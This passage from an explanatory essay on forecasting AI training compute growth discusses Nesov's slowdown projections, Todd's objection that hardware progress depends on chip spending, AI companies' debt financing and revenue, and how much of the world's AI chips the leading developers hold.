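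Nesov came close to the same figure after dropping his assumption of flat spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19 to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI companies' budgets grow similarly after the AI boom, spending rises about 1.1x a year. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, compute then grows about 1.55x a year, which brings the second 2,000x increase forward to around 2045.

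The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but the two people compared and adjusted their assumptions as they worked. Both expected growth to slow to about a third of its previous rate, measured in doublings. Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

### Whether hardware would keep improving without growing sales

The calculations above treat spending and hardware as separate inputs, but Benjamin Todd objected in the comments that they are connected. Companies have had to put more and more money and researchers into improving chips at a steady rate, and chip sales fund that research. If spending on chips stops growing, research budgets stop growing too, and Todd thought gains in hardware efficiency might then drop to nearly zero.

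Nesov replied that the 1.4x trend was an anchor for predictions and that he was not confident it would last. The number of transistors per chip had mostly stopped following Moore's law, yet price-performance had kept improving, and people in earlier decades had also found it hard to predict what would keep progress going. He agreed that the slowdown would be worse than he had described if price-performance stalled, but thought spending would probably keep rising somewhat as more people adopted AI, which would partly offset the loss.

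Todd accepted this but held to his main point, that hardware progress depends on how much people spend on chips. Nesov answered that new chip technology takes many years to reach the market, so the research that companies paid for during the boom of 2022 to 2030 could still produce better chips in the 2030s. He added that if higher spending hadn't clearly sped up hardware progress recently, it was not obvious that lower growth in spending would slow it much.

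The objection greatly affects the projection to 2035. If hardware improves 37% a year throughout, training compute grows 1,000-fold. If hardware stopped improving when spending stopped growing in mid-2028, total growth would remain at 110-fold. If price-performance took twice as long to double after 2028, total growth would be about 330-fold. A forecaster who assumes low spending but a standard hardware trend may therefore still be too optimistic.

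High spending can also reduce price-performance in the short run. If developers want more chips than manufacturers can make, they bid up the price, and each dollar buys less computing. In the first months of 2026, hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), even though newer chips offered better value to companies that bought them.

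### Whether money will run out first

Nesov's date for the slowdown depends on what investors will fund. In the comments, he suggested that the winning companies might settle at around $100 billion a year, like the largest technology firms, unless AI got much better. In that case, the comparison would be with the tens of trillions of dollars that employers pay in wages.

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. The paper doesn't consider this a reasonable forecast, but argues that revenue growth must either slow down within that time or change the economy drastically, and that each further year of tripling is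 evidence for drastic change.

Companies can also spend well ahead of their revenue. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing infrastructure plan when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan. Investors lent $34.5 billion of this to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that loan if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, which is repaid after the rest.

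Spending growth therefore looks unlikely to end in 2026 or 2027. The same evidence is weaker for 2029, when a system on Nesov's path would cost more than $300 billion. The loans depend on Anthropic's future revenue and on guarantees from suppliers that profit from the sale, so if revenue growth fell, new loans could quickly become harder to get.

### The share of the world's chips

Leading developers could also run short of chips before they run short of money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. With Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI included, the total is probably less than half. The rest serves smaller developers and other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media.

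As long as others hold so many of the chips, a leading developer can expand without new ones by taking over some of theirs. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, an existing cluster equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Much of the remaining capacity is under long contracts, so taking it over may be slow and expensive.

In a simple example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. According to more recent data, the total grows about 2.6x a year. At that rate, their share would reach 80% in a little over three years, around the second half of 2029. Nesov reached a similar date by asking who would pay.

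If other leading developers also expand, the spare capacity will run out sooner. But manufacturers could speed up production. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. This is only one supplier in one quarter, but it equals a tenth of all the computing power chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

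Once the leading developers hold most of the chips, their computing can grow only as fast as the world's total. Worldwide investment would then have to rise almost threefold each year to keep their computing growing 4x a year while price-performance improves 1.4x a year. Epoch AI expects that investment to be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, or nearly 1% of world output. At that pace, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2029 and $23 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

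Even if investment stopped growing, the slowdown would be more gradual than in the projection to 2035, because developers would keep using their old chips alongside the new ones. Suppose capacity had been tripling each year when investment became flat. The capacity bought each year would still grow 1.4x annually because of better price-performance. If nobody retired any chips, total capacity would grow 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third, and then approach 1.4x.
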